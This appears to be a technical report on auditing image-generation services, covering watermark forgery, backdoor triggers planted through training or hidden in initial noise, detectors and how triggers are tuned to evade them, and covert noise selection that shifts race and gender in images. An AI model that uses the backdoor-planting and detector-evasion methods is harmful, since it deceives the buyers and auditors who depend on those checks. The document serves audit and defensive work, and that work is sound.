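| False positive rate | Forgeries that pass | Genuine marks found | Chance matches | Forged marks found | Share of marks that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no forgers | 9,500 | 9,900 | 0 | 49.0% |
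| 1% | 90% | 9,500 | 9,890 | 900 | 46.8% |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 9,500 | 1 | 900 | 91.3% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 9,500 | 1 | 100 | 98.9% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, which is common in research papers, about half the detected marks are wrong even without any forgers. Lowering the rate to one in a million removes nearly all the chance matches but none of the forgeries, so any further improvement has to come from a defence against forgery. If that defence also lowered detection from 95% to 90%, 98.9% of detected marks would still be genuine, though the provider would miss 500 more of its own pictures.

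These shares assume a random sample of the website, but disputed pictures are not one, because someone who forges a mark to incriminate a user or discredit a photograph wants others to test it. If the disputed pictures carry as many forged marks as genuine ones, and 90% of the forgeries pass the test, only 51% of the detected marks are genuine, however low the false positive rate is.

### What a present, absent or damaged mark supports

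A mark found at a strict threshold is good evidence that the picture's noise came from a marked block, directly or through a copy. Whoever made the picture had access to the provider's service, the key or at least one marked picture. To conclude that the provider's model made this particular picture, or that a named user requested it, an investigator needs a second piece of evidence, such as a matching log entry, a content code that fits the picture or a regenerated original.

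An auditor who wants to know whether a service marks its output has an easier task. No forger has handled pictures taken directly from the service, so marks found in several of them show that it does.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture was never marked if someone had a reason to remove it. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks*, removal left no detectable Gaussian Shading marks in pictures from any of the four models, and detectable Tree-Ring marks in at most 14% of pictures, with visible loss of quality. Jain and colleagues removed Tree-Ring from 94% to 99% of pictures but Gaussian Shading from only 11% to 70%.

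Suppose that, before it is checked, a picture has a 50% chance of coming from a provider whose detector recognises 95% of its pictures. Finding no mark lowers that chance to about 5%. If half the provider's pictures had gone through a removal method that always works, finding no mark would lower it only to 34%. Under SemBind, a picture with no detected mark can also be a failed forgery, because the detector gives the same result for a rejected forgery as for an unmarked picture.

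A damaged mark is harder to interpret. Suppose 155 of Gaussian Shading's 256 message bits match, but the detector requires 167. About one in 2,000 unmarked images would match a given user's message this well, so the result is worth following up if the investigator already suspected that user, but not if the name came from a search of all users. A real but weakened mark could come from heavy compression, editing or a forger using an unrelated model, and the investigator can't tell which from the score alone.

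The investigator can look for a better copy of the picture or try a more accurate inversion. Tripwire-WM has a separate verdict, "unverified", for pictures whose mark is readable but whose content code is not. This verdict neither attributes the picture to the provider nor reports a forgery, which is a sensible rule for damaged marks in general.

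## How to check a model for triggers hidden in the noise

Unlike a noise watermark, which works with an ordinary model, a noise trigger needs a tampered one. The attacker trains the model to behave normally on ordinary noise but produce a chosen output when the noise contains a certain pattern. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. The usual quality tests miss it because they use ordinary noise.

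### How training plants a trigger

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced the first attack of this kind, BadDiffusion. It leaves most of the training unchanged. For a small share of the examples, it replaces the picture with the attacker's target $y$ and mixes in a trigger $r$:

$$x'_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,y+(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x'_t$ is the network's input at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as in ordinary training. At step 0 the input is the target. Over the following steps the target fades and the trigger gets stronger, until at the last step the input is practically $r+\epsilon$, ordinary noise with the trigger added.

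On these examples the network learns to report part of the trigger along with the noise. The correct answer is $\epsilon+\lambda_t r$, where

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}}}$$

Each generation step removes a little of the trigger and brings the picture closer to the target. In one demonstration, the trigger was a pair of eyeglasses added to the initial noise of a face-generating model, and the output was always the same picture of a cat. BadDiffusion doesn't change the sampler, so the attacker only has to add the trigger to fresh Gaussian noise.

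TrojDiff, which Chen, Song and Li published in 2023, blends the trigger $\delta$ with the noise:

$$x'_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,y+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\big((1-\gamma)\,\delta+\gamma\,\epsilon\big)$$

The setting $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much ordinary noise remains. Deng and colleagues explain that intermediate values work best, because triggered noise is hard for the model to distinguish from ordinary noise if $\gamma$ is too high, and traces of the trigger can remain in the picture if it is too low. The target can be one fixed image or any picture from a chosen class, such as horses. TrojDiff uses a modified sampler, so the attacker must control the sampler as well as the noise.

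Chou and colleagues found that tampering with 5% of the training examples was enough to plant a trigger, and that a few rounds of extra training could add one to a finished model. In *DisDet*, Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested tampered models that make 32 × 32 pictures. Noise with TrojDiff's trigger produced the target every time when the target was one fixed image, and 90% of the time when it was a class of pictures. On ordinary noise, the clean model had an FID of 4.60 and the tampered ones scored between 4.52 and 4.74, so a buyer who checked only the quality of ordinary outputs would have no reason to reject the tampered models.

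### Who has to deliver the trigger

In these attacks, someone has to put the trigger into the noise before a tampered model does harm, because an ordinary draw almost never contains a strong trigger. This could be the provider, the developer of the image program, or a customer of a service that accepts noise from its users. Chou and colleagues also consider models that restore or fill in damaged pictures, where the trigger can arrive in an uploaded image.

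Triggers hidden in the noise most concern an auditor when a provider controls both the model and the noise. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks of this kind have little practical value because the attacker can't reach the noise on a victim's machine. That is a fair objection when the victim runs a downloaded model with trustworthy software, but it doesn't apply to such a provider. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) describes a start-up that unknowingly builds a tampered model into a paid service. If the service accepts noise from its customers, one of them could set off the backdoor.

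### Why training absorbs a pattern in the noise

A network trained to estimate noise receives that noise as part of its input. Rearranging the ordinary training formula gives

$$\epsilon=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

The network can therefore reduce its error by recognising the picture $x_0$ and subtracting it, or by recognising a regularity in the noise $\epsilon$. Training rewards both equally. A trigger is such a regularity, and because it always appears with the target, the network can also use it to identify which picture to recover.

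Deng and colleagues first used structured number streams for every random choice in training, then only for the noise, and then only for the other choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures. The streams had nearly their full effect when used only for the noise, and almost none when used only for the other choices.

Deng and colleagues adjusted each structured stream so that its values followed a bell curve. Models trained on a stream did better on it than on ordinary noise, and shuffling the stream removed most of that advantage. The models had therefore learned mainly the order of the values, which a test of how often each value occurs can't detect.

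A network can even learn a specific stretch of a noise generator's output. In one run on real photographs, the error fell to about 0.022 on the noise used in training but was 0.048 on another stretch from the same generator.

Models trained only on structured noise made badly degraded pictures from ordinary noise, which a buyer would notice at once. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff avoid this degradation by also training on ordinary noise. The experiments don't show how faint a pattern a large commercial model could learn.

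### Fainter triggers and triggers that need no accomplice

Early triggers were recognisable shapes, such as a grey box or a stop sign. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) instead finds the trigger by optimisation, alternating between two steps. The first adjusts the trigger until the current model turns triggered noise into the attacker's target, while limiting how much the trigger can change any single value in the noise. The second trains the model on both ordinary and triggered examples.

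Hardly anyone looks at the noise, so whether a program can detect a trigger matters more than whether a person can see it. Li and colleagues also propose a trigger that varies from image to image, made by adding a second Gaussian draw, centred on the trigger, to the ordinary noise. Implemented as described, this doubles the variance of every number. The squared length of a block of 16,384 numbers would then be about 90 standard deviations too high, and the simplest length check would detect the trigger unless the attacker rescaled the noise.

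TEMPO-Diffusion describes an attack in which the attacker doesn't have to deliver a trigger. Aiken and colleagues imagine a company that downloads a model to make extra training pictures, for example of traffic signs. The attacker has trained the model to respond to a small pattern, but only during part of the generation process and only for one class of picture. Ordinary noise then sets off the backdoor in some pictures of that class, and the company trains its own classifier on them.

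When the backdoor had a 4 × 4 trigger and a response window in the middle of generation, ordinary noise set it off in 2.7% to 28.5% of pictures of the chosen class and in fewer than 1% of other pictures. The rate depended on the dataset, the kind of target and the sampler. Adding the trigger on purpose raised the rate to between 30% and 98% with the deterministic DDIM sampler. Adding it often made little difference with DDPM, presumably because fresh noise at each step overwrites the trigger before the response window begins.

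Ordinary noise set off the backdoor much more often when the trigger was small. On one traffic-sign dataset, this happened about 15% of the time with a 4 × 4 trigger and 1% with an 8 × 8 trigger, probably because noise is more likely to resemble a smaller pattern by chance.

Aiken and colleagues set the poisoning rate as a share of the chosen class rather than of the whole dataset, so the attack can leave other classes untouched. The change in FID, which they call negligible, ranged from −1.8 to +3.2 with DDPM and DDIM but reached +6.3 with another sampler. A careful buyer might notice an increase that large.

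The backdoor also affected classifiers trained on the generated pictures. They gave the attacker's chosen answer on 18% to 100% of test pictures that contained the backdoor's visible sign, a small magenta square. Their accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than five percentage points.

### Testing the noise before it reaches the model

If an auditor can see the noise, the cheapest check is to compare its values with those of ordinary noise. DisDet sorts the numbers in a block into 50 bins and computes

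$$D=\sum_{b=1}^{50}P_b\,\log\frac{P_b}{Q_b}$$

Here $P_b$ is the share of the block's numbers in bin $b$, and $Q_b$ is the same share for ordinary noise. The score is near zero when the two distributions match. Sui and colleagues set the threshold three standard deviations above the average score of ordinary blocks.

For the 32 × 32 model, the threshold was 0.067. Noise with TrojDiff's trigger scored 0.183 on average, and noise with BadDiffusion's scored 0.269. The test caught every triggered block and wrongly flagged about 0.2% of ordinary ones. At that rate, a service that makes a million images a day would get around 2,000 false alarms a day.

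The group then trained a trigger to pass the group's own test. Between 99.8% and 99.9% of the triggered blocks passed, about the same share as for ordinary noise. The attack still worked more than 99% of the time when the target was a fixed image, and 80% to 86% of the time when the target was a class of images. On ordinary noise, the tampered model's FID was slightly better than the clean model's.

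An auditor could easily find this trigger by measuring the correlation between just two blocks of noise that contain it. Sui and colleagues set $\gamma=0.6$, so the random part of each number has a variance of 0.36. For the values to look like standard Gaussian noise, the fixed trigger must supply the other 0.64. Two triggered blocks should then have a correlation of about 0.64, whereas two ordinary blocks of this size (3,072 numbers) have a correlation of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.018. DisDet misses the trigger because the test does not use the position of each number, and for the same reason it would miss the ordered streams that Deng and colleagues used.

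### How many blocks expose a faint trigger

A much fainter trigger can hide in a single block. Suppose the latent has 16,384 numbers and the attacker adds a fixed pattern $\delta$ of length 4, meaning that its squared entries add up to 16. If the pattern is spread evenly, each number moves by only 1/32 of its standard deviation. The squared length of the noise becomes

$$\|z+\delta\|^2=\|z\|^2+2\,z\cdot\delta+16$$

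The middle term averages zero, so the squared length rises by 16 on average. The squared length has a standard deviation of 181, so the rise is 0.09 standard deviations. Someone who doesn't know the pattern can learn almost nothing from one such block.

A tester who knows the pattern $\delta$ can measure how far the noise $z$ extends along it by computing $s=z\cdot\delta/\|\delta\|$. The mean of $s$ is 0 for ordinary noise and 4 for triggered noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the tester flags every block with $s$ above 2, they will flag 2.3% of ordinary blocks and miss 2.3% of triggered ones.

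Without the pattern, the tester can average several triggered blocks. Averaging $m$ blocks reduces the random part but leaves the trigger unchanged. With 34 blocks, the squared length of the average should be about 482 for ordinary noise, with a standard deviation of 5.3. The trigger adds 16, or three standard deviations. In general, the shift in standard deviations is

$$\frac{m\,\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

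where $n$ is the number of values in a block. The table gives the result for several trigger lengths.

| Length of trigger | Shift in one block's squared length, in standard deviations | Error each way if the tester knows the pattern | Triggered blocks to average for a shift of three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 16% | 136 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 2.3% | 34 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.003% | 9 |
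| 16 | 1.4 | practically 0 | 3 |

Like a tester who knows the pattern, the model has to detect the trigger from a single block. If it responds to 97.7% of blocks with a trigger of length 4, it must also respond to at least 2.3% of ordinary blocks. An attacker who wants fewer accidental responses has to use a stronger trigger, which takes fewer blocks to expose, or accept that the backdoor will fail more often. The trained trigger that passed DisDet had a length of about 44, so it was far from this limit.

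An attacker who can set only the seed could still use a faint trigger, by choosing a seed whose noise happens to contain it. About one ordinary block in 32,000 extends at least 4 along any given direction, so about 136,000 of the 4.3 billion blocks that PyTorch's CPU generator can produce would carry the trigger at typical strength or above. Aiken and colleagues describe an earlier attack, DevilDiffusion, that relies on uncommon seeds in this way.

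Averaging works best when every block carries the same trigger. If only a share $f$ of the blocks carries it, the average contains $f\delta$, and the number of blocks needed grows to $34/f^2$. That is about 3,400 blocks if one in ten carries the trigger, and about 340,000 if one in a hundred does. An attacker who triggers the backdoor only for a few selected users would be very hard to catch this way.

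Varying the trigger has a similar effect. If the attacker picks at random from 100 unrelated patterns, the patterns largely cancel out and the tester again needs about 3,400 blocks. If the attacker adds a pattern half the time and subtracts it half the time, it averages to zero however many blocks the tester collects. The tester must then look for a direction along which the blocks vary more than clean noise would.

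In principle, a trigger could differ in every block and still follow a secret rule, as the signs of the noise values do in the PRC watermark. But it would probably be hard to train a model to respond to such a trigger, because the model would have to learn something similar to PRC's parity checks, which neural networks failed to learn from images.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

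An auditor who has the model but no suspicious noise can search for a pattern that makes the model misbehave. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, start with a random pattern, add it to a batch of ordinary noises and generate the images. An image-recognition network turns each of the $N$ images into a list of numbers $e_i$ that describes its content. The program then adjusts the pattern to reduce

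$$\ell_s=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

This loss falls as the images become more alike. Clean models also have patterns that make all their images alike, but those images are usually a plain colour or meaningless noise. A second term therefore penalises images with very little or very much detail. Removing this term reduced the method's accuracy from 97–100% to 51–75%. The program reports a backdoor if at least half the images are near copies of one another by its similarity measure.

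Jiang and colleagues tested 177 clean models and 196 that had been tampered with using BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion, which extends BadDiffusion to more samplers and model types. Average accuracy was between 97% and 100% for every type of model. But for attacks that target a whole class, they lowered the similarity threshold for counting images as near copies from 0.9 to 0.75. An auditor who doesn't know the kind of attack would have to choose the threshold without guidance.

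Truong and Le look for the trigger inside the generation process. A model tampered with by BadDiffusion removes the share $\lambda_t$ of the trigger at step $t$, so the correct pattern should make the network's output resemble $\lambda_t\delta$. Their program, PureDiffusion, searches for a pattern that minimises

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\lambda_t\,\delta\big\|^2$$

over the first 50 generation steps, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network and the trial pattern $\delta$ is part of the starting noise. An earlier method, Elijah, used only the first step and assumed that $\lambda_t=0.5$. By the formula above, that is about right for BadDiffusion at that step, but it ignores the evidence in the later ones. PureDiffusion then refines the pattern so that different noises lead the network to remove similar content.

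The program reports a backdoor if the recovered pattern makes the images at least five times more alike, or if the pattern differs too much from patterns recovered from clean models. Truong and Le compared the program with Elijah and another method, TERD, on 200 tampered and 100 clean models. The harder triggers included warning signs and a large stop sign.

| Attack and trigger | Caught by Elijah | Caught by TERD | Caught by PureDiffusion |
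|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, standard | 89.1% | 96.2% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, standard | 43.2% | 92.5% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, standard | 11.5% | 88.9% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion, harder | 25.0% | 11.7% | 92.6% |
| TrojDiff, harder | 15.9% | 65.5% | 98.3% |
| VillanDiffusion, harder | 8.2% | 5.8% | 76.2% |

PureDiffusion wrongly flagged 4.3% of clean models in the last test and none in the others. The tests included so few clean models that the actual false alarm rate could be about 3% even where none were flagged. If one model in a thousand on a download site is tampered with, most alarms could be false. An auditor can settle most of these cases by looking at the images, because a recovered pattern that turns any noise into the same recognisable picture is strong evidence of tampering.

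The detection rates also depend on the setup. Jiang and colleagues found that Elijah perfectly separated clean models from those tampered with by BadDiffusion, while Truong and Le found it was right only 75% of the time, even on standard triggers. Jiang's group trained Elijah's detector on known clean and tampered models, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies report tests at poisoning rates of 10% or more, but Chou and colleagues found that 5% was enough for an attack. Elijah and TERD did badly at 10%, so results at lower rates would be useful.

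Attackers can try to defeat either of PureDiffusion's two tests. When the attack used three target images, the outputs varied more, so the similarity test alone caught only 52% of tampered models. When the trigger was kept close to Gaussian noise, the test of the pattern itself caught only 24%. The two tests together caught at least 97% in each case. Truong and Le did not report results for a model that combined several targets with a near-Gaussian trigger, which would challenge both tests at once.

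TEMPO-Diffusion's triggers are harder to find. Aiken and colleagues ran Elijah on it and counted a trigger as recovered if it set off the backdoor more often than ordinary noise did. With its original setting, Elijah recovered a trigger in 0 of 15 attempts on one dataset, 15 of 15 on another and 12 of 15 on the third. Many of the recovered triggers had only a weak effect. The auditor also has to search each class separately. With 40 classes of traffic sign, five attempts per class and 512 images per attempt, the auditor has to examine 102,400 images.

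Aiken and colleagues did not test their attack against DisDet or Diff-Cleanse. They argue that DisDet relies on suspicious noise and Diff-Cleanse on unusually similar outputs, and that their attack doesn't have to produce either. The argument is plausible, but it has not been tested for Diff-Cleanse.

Reconstructing a trigger takes fairly little computing time for small models. PureDiffusion's search took about 40 seconds on a single graphics card and recovered a trigger that worked more than 80% of the time. Most models in these studies make small pictures and take no text prompt. A backdoor in a text-to-image model may respond only to certain prompts, so the auditor would have to repeat the search for many prompts.

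In almost half of Truong and Le's tests, the recovered pattern worked better than the original. An auditor therefore doesn't need to find the exact trigger, since many similar patterns can set off the same backdoor. An attacker can use the same search to strengthen a trigger. Refining the attacker's own trigger this way brought its success rate to 100% after 20 rounds of training, while the original reached about 90% after 100 rounds.

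After finding a backdoor, the auditor can reject the model or try to repair it. Jiang and colleagues removed the 1% to 2% of the network's channels whose response to the recovered trigger most exceeded their response to ordinary input, then retrained the model briefly. This reduced the attacks' success to nearly zero but raised FID by about 3 to 4 points.

### Inspecting the images

If the auditor draws the noise, inspecting the images rarely exposes BadDiffusion or TrojDiff, because the noise lacks the trigger. Inspection can expose TEMPO-Diffusion, which responds to ordinary noise. The lowest rate of bad images that Aiken and colleagues measured with DDPM and DDIM was 2.7%. At that rate, an auditor needs about 110 images of the affected class for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad image, or 4,400 images to cover 40 classes. The auditor also has to recognise the sign of an attack. The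 researchers used an easily spotted magenta square so that they could count it automatically, but a real attacker would choose something subtler.

When someone else supplies the noise, the auditor can disturb it and check whether the output images stay too alike. Jiang and colleagues' UFID method works this way. A large disturbance to ordinary noise gives a different picture, but if the noise carries the trigger for a fixed-image backdoor, the model may keep producing the target. The test works less well when the attacker has many targets, as in TEMPO-Diffusion.

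The experiments by Deng and colleagues suggest a more direct check for an auditor who has both the model and the provider's logged noise. The auditor can run the same prompts with the logged noise and with freshly drawn noise, then compare the two sets of images. If they differ consistently, the auditor can shuffle the numbers within each logged block and run the prompts again. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the numbers, so if the difference disappears, the arrangement caused it. This result wouldn't prove that anyone tampered with the model, because a provider can also bias an ordinary model's images by choosing among ordinary noises.

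## How choosing among ordinary noises biases images, and how to measure it

A provider can influence what people see through its choice of initial noise, without changing the model or the prompt. Given the prompt "a photo of a doctor", some noises lead to a man and others to a woman. A provider that draws several noises and keeps the one it likes best (noise selection), or adjusts a noise until the picture gets a better score (noise optimization), changes how often each kind of picture appears. Every picture can look normal, so the bias has to be measured as an average over many pictures.

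### Keeping the best of several noises

Suppose a trait appears in a share $p$ of the pictures that a model makes from some prompt. The provider draws $n$ noises, makes a picture from each, and delivers one with the trait if it can. All $n$ pictures lack the trait with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the user sees the trait with probability

$$q=1-(1-p)^n$$

If half the ordinary pictures have the trait, a provider who draws two pictures and keeps one with the trait whenever possible raises the trait's share to 75%. If only one picture in a hundred has it, the provider needs about 300 draws for a 95% chance of finding one.

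The main drawback for the provider is the extra computing time, which it can reduce by stopping at the first suitable picture. If half of pictures have the desired trait and the provider tries at most twice, it makes 1.5 pictures per request on average. It could avoid the extra computing by reusing seeds whose typical effects it already knows, such as those in *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* that tend to produce greyscale pictures, but reused seeds are easy to recognise.

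The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far selection moves the pictures away from ordinary ones. For a tester who knows both distributions, it is the average evidence of selection that each picture provides, on a logarithmic scale. If the provider ranks pictures by a fine-grained score with no ties, the divergence is easy to work out. Let $u$ be a picture's rank among all possible pictures, scaled from 0 to 1. An ordinary picture's rank is uniform, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

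$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Many papers on language models, where the same method is common, treat this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one of them preferred. The true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.69$, because further draws change almost nothing once the preferred outcome is nearly certain, while the formula keeps growing with $n$. For a yes-or-no trait, the exact value is

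$$D=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

| Share before | Noises drawn | Share after | Exact divergence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 4 | 94% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 10 | 99.9% | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 2 | 19% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% | 0.13 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 2.27 | 3.62 |

In the first row, about 53 pictures are enough, on average, to make the observed results 1,000 times more likely under selection than without it.

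If the provider selects noise only by whether it produces the trait, the noise it keeps is an ordinary draw in every other respect. Compared with unselected noise, it is $q/p$ times as likely to be one that produces the trait, and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ times as likely to be one that doesn't. An auditor who has the provider's complete noise logs and knows the trait can therefore detect the selection no better by examining the noise itself than by counting how often the trait appears.

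### Adjusting the noise to raise a score

Noise optimization can reach pictures that selection would take too long to find. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, start from an ordinary noise $z$, generate the picture $G(z)$, and score it with several reward models $R_i$. These are networks that estimate how much people would like a picture or how well it fits the prompt. The program then changes the noise in the direction that raises the score fastest:

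$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z\Big[K(z)+\sum_i\lambda_iR_i\big(G(z)\big)\Big],\qquad K(z)=(d-1)\ln\|z\|-\frac{\|z\|^2}{2}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each change, $\lambda_i$ is the weight of each reward model, and $d$ is the number of values in the noise. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed. The term $K$ is largest when the squared length of the noise is $d-1$, so it keeps the noise close to the thin shell where ordinary draws lie. Noise optimized this way may well pass a length check, but it can still have unusual structure because $K$ controls only length. Eyring and colleagues suspect that the procedure adds structure.

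To work out how to change the noise, the program has to trace the noise's effect back through every generation step, which is slow and unstable when there are many steps. Earlier methods took 10 to 40 minutes per picture. ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds because it uses models that are trained to imitate a slower model in a single step. For one of these, SD-Turbo, 50 adjustments to the noise raised the score for giving objects the requested colours from 0.55 to 0.78. In a user study, people preferred the optimized pictures to the model's ordinary ones up to 77% of the time.

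Optimization can also work from example pictures. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, found that Stable Diffusion produced poor images of about a quarter of the 1,000 object classes in a standard image collection, mostly classes with fewer than 10,000 examples in the model's training data. They suspected the model could draw these objects, but only from a small part of the noise space.

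SeedSelect typically takes three to five reference pictures of the object and adjusts the noise until the generated picture resembles them, both in content, measured with an image-recognition network, and in the latent itself. This takes one to four minutes per picture, or seconds if each new search starts from a noise that already works. Image quality was only slightly worse, with an FID of 6.5 against 6.4 for ordinary generation. The tests used reference pictures of objects such as pay phones and oxygen masks, but nothing in the method limits it to objects.

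### When a quality score changes who appears

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined whether optimizing noise for a quality score also changes the race or gender of the person in the picture. They needed starting noises that produced people of different races and genders from prompts that mentioned neither, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Randomly drawn noises rarely give that much variety in these models, so they searched for suitable ones with a method modelled on SeedSelect.

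The search covered 120 combinations of four races, two genders and 15 occupations. For each one, the group made three reference pictures with a separate model, using a prompt that named the race and gender. Their program then adjusted a random noise until the model under test produced a picture of a similar person. Searching with only the neutral prompt often failed, so the group ran 200 steps with a prompt that named the gender, then 200 with the neutral prompt.

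Some searches still failed, especially for combinations that the models rarely draw, so the groups were unequal in size. When a search succeeded, the noise alone determined the person's apparent race and gender, while the prompt stayed neutral. A provider could deliberately choose noise in the same way to control the apparent race and gender of the people in its images.

The group then ran ReNO from these noises, optimizing for one reward model at a time. HPS and ImageReward are trained on people's preferences between pictures, while CLIP measures how well a picture matches a text. A classifier labelled the subjects before and after optimization. Of the subjects it first labelled non-White, it labelled 89.2% White after optimization for HPS, 76.1% for ImageReward, and 36.2% for CLIP. White subjects overwhelmingly stayed White. Optimizing for ImageReward also changed more than 39% of female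 subjects to male, and optimizing for CLIP changed more than 26%.

The group's reverse experiment suggests that the changes in race were not a general drift back to the people the model usually draws. Such a drift was a concern because the starting noises came from a long search, and any disturbance might have undone its effect. The drift should have appeared whether the group raised or lowered the score. But when they lowered it, non-White subjects mostly kept their race, and lowering HPS or ImageReward turned more of the other subjects Black. The ranking of the three scores is less certain, because the group gave each one a different weight.

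A second set of tests suggests why the shifts happen. The group scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average, even when the prompt was unflattering, such as "a photo of a dishonest person". For occupations, scores tended to be higher for men in jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and for women in jobs that mostly women hold. Optimizing the noise to raise such a score therefore pushes the pictures towards the higher-scoring group. Choosing the highest-scoring of several pictures made from ordinary noise should push the same way, though the group tested only optimization.

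Optimizing for PickScore, another preference model, also raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as unsuitable for work, by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The prompts named the subject's gender and often an everyday activity, such as eating a pizza. The area of exposed skin grew 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones. The largest rise in flagged pictures, 25 points, came from a one-step version of the model PixArt-α.

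Nobody intended these shifts. The reward models' developers wanted to measure quality, and Abdel Magid and colleagues were checking whether the models did so. A company that uses such a score to improve its service's pictures could unknowingly change who appears in them. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a shift alone that the provider meant to cause it.

The percentages come from three one-step models, which have biases of their own, and models that take many steps may respond differently. The group also ran 100 adjustments per picture, twice as many as Eyring and colleagues, which may have strengthened the effect.

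The race and gender labels came from an automatic classifier. It compared each picture with average portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender, and chose the closest of eight groups. The researchers stress that this measures resemblance, not identity. Another problem is that the classifier uses CLIP, which was also one of the scores, and HPS is a retrained version of CLIP. Optimizing a picture for one network can change a related network's label more than it changes what a person sees. The published examples show visible changes of race, but having people check the labels would make the percentages more convincing.

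General measures of variety could miss these biases. Eyring and colleagues found that ReNO lowered the average similarity between SD-Turbo's pictures from 0.77 to 0.71. They used different prompts and combined four reward models, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. But pictures can vary more in layout and colour while the people in them become more uniform, so an auditor has to measure the trait of interest directly.

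### Making a model fail, and steering a robot

Noise can also make a model ignore the prompt. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presents SAGE, a system that starts from an ordinary noise and changes each number in it by at most 1 until the requested object disappears from the picture. A prompt for a cat might then give a distorted shape or an empty garden. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, human annotators confirmed that 80.7% of the failures SAGE found were real and not mistakes by the image classifiers that guided the search.

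Most of these noises looked ordinary by simple tests. Liu and colleagues checked the mean, variance and shape of the distribution, and flagged 12.7% of the noises, compared with 75% of those from a standard attack. The shape test alone wrongly flags about 5% of truly ordinary draws, so the excess over chance is small. But none of these checks depends on the order of the numbers, so they could miss traces that a search like this leaves there.

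For some objects, an attacker wouldn't need to search for noises that fail. Liu and colleagues report that in the categories Stable Diffusion 1.5 handled worst, 9.2% of ordinary draws gave pictures unrelated to the prompt. By the formula above, a provider that kept the worst of ten noises would raise the failure rate to 62%. To the user, the service would seem bad at drawing that subject.

Robots that use a diffusion model to turn noise and camera images into movements can also be steered through the noise. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small second network to pick the noise according to what the robot observed, and rewarded it when the robot succeeded. They never changed the original model or looked at its weights. In some cases the robot's success rate rose from 20% to 90% in fewer than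 50 attempts.

Even one fixed block of noise can steer a robot. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, replaced the robot's fresh random draws with a single well-chosen noise and improved its performance in 46 of 51 tasks. On a simulated obstacle course, they tried 300 fixed noises, and different ones sent the robot along different routes, including one that no human demonstration had used. Both groups wanted more capable robots, but the same search would work with a harmful goal. An auditor would spot a fixed noise immediately in a log, but noise that changes with the robot's surroundings would be harder to recognise.

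### How many images an audit needs

Suppose a provider keeps the better of two noises in one request out of five and draws honestly for the rest. If the trait normally appears in half the pictures, its share becomes

$$0.2\times75\%+0.8\times50\%=55\%$$

The auditor sends the same prompt many times and counts the trait. The number of pictures needed depends on how often the auditor is willing to be wrong. The usual choice is a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider (the significance level) and an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one (the power). If the auditor already knows the honest share $p_0$, the number needed to detect a share $p_1$ is

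$$N=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2\approx780$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the two error rates.

Usually the auditor doesn't know the honest share and has to estimate it from honest pictures made with the same model, prompt and settings. Both measured shares then vary by chance, so the auditor needs about 1,560 honest pictures and the same number from the provider. The table shows how quickly the required number of pictures grows as the provider selects less often.

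| Requests in which the provider keeps the better of two | Share of trait | Pictures needed if the honest share is known | Pictures needed from each side if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 29 | 58 |
| 1 in 5 | 55% | 780 | 1,560 |
| 1 in 20 | 51.25% | 12,600 | 25,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 50.25% | 314,000 | 628,000 |

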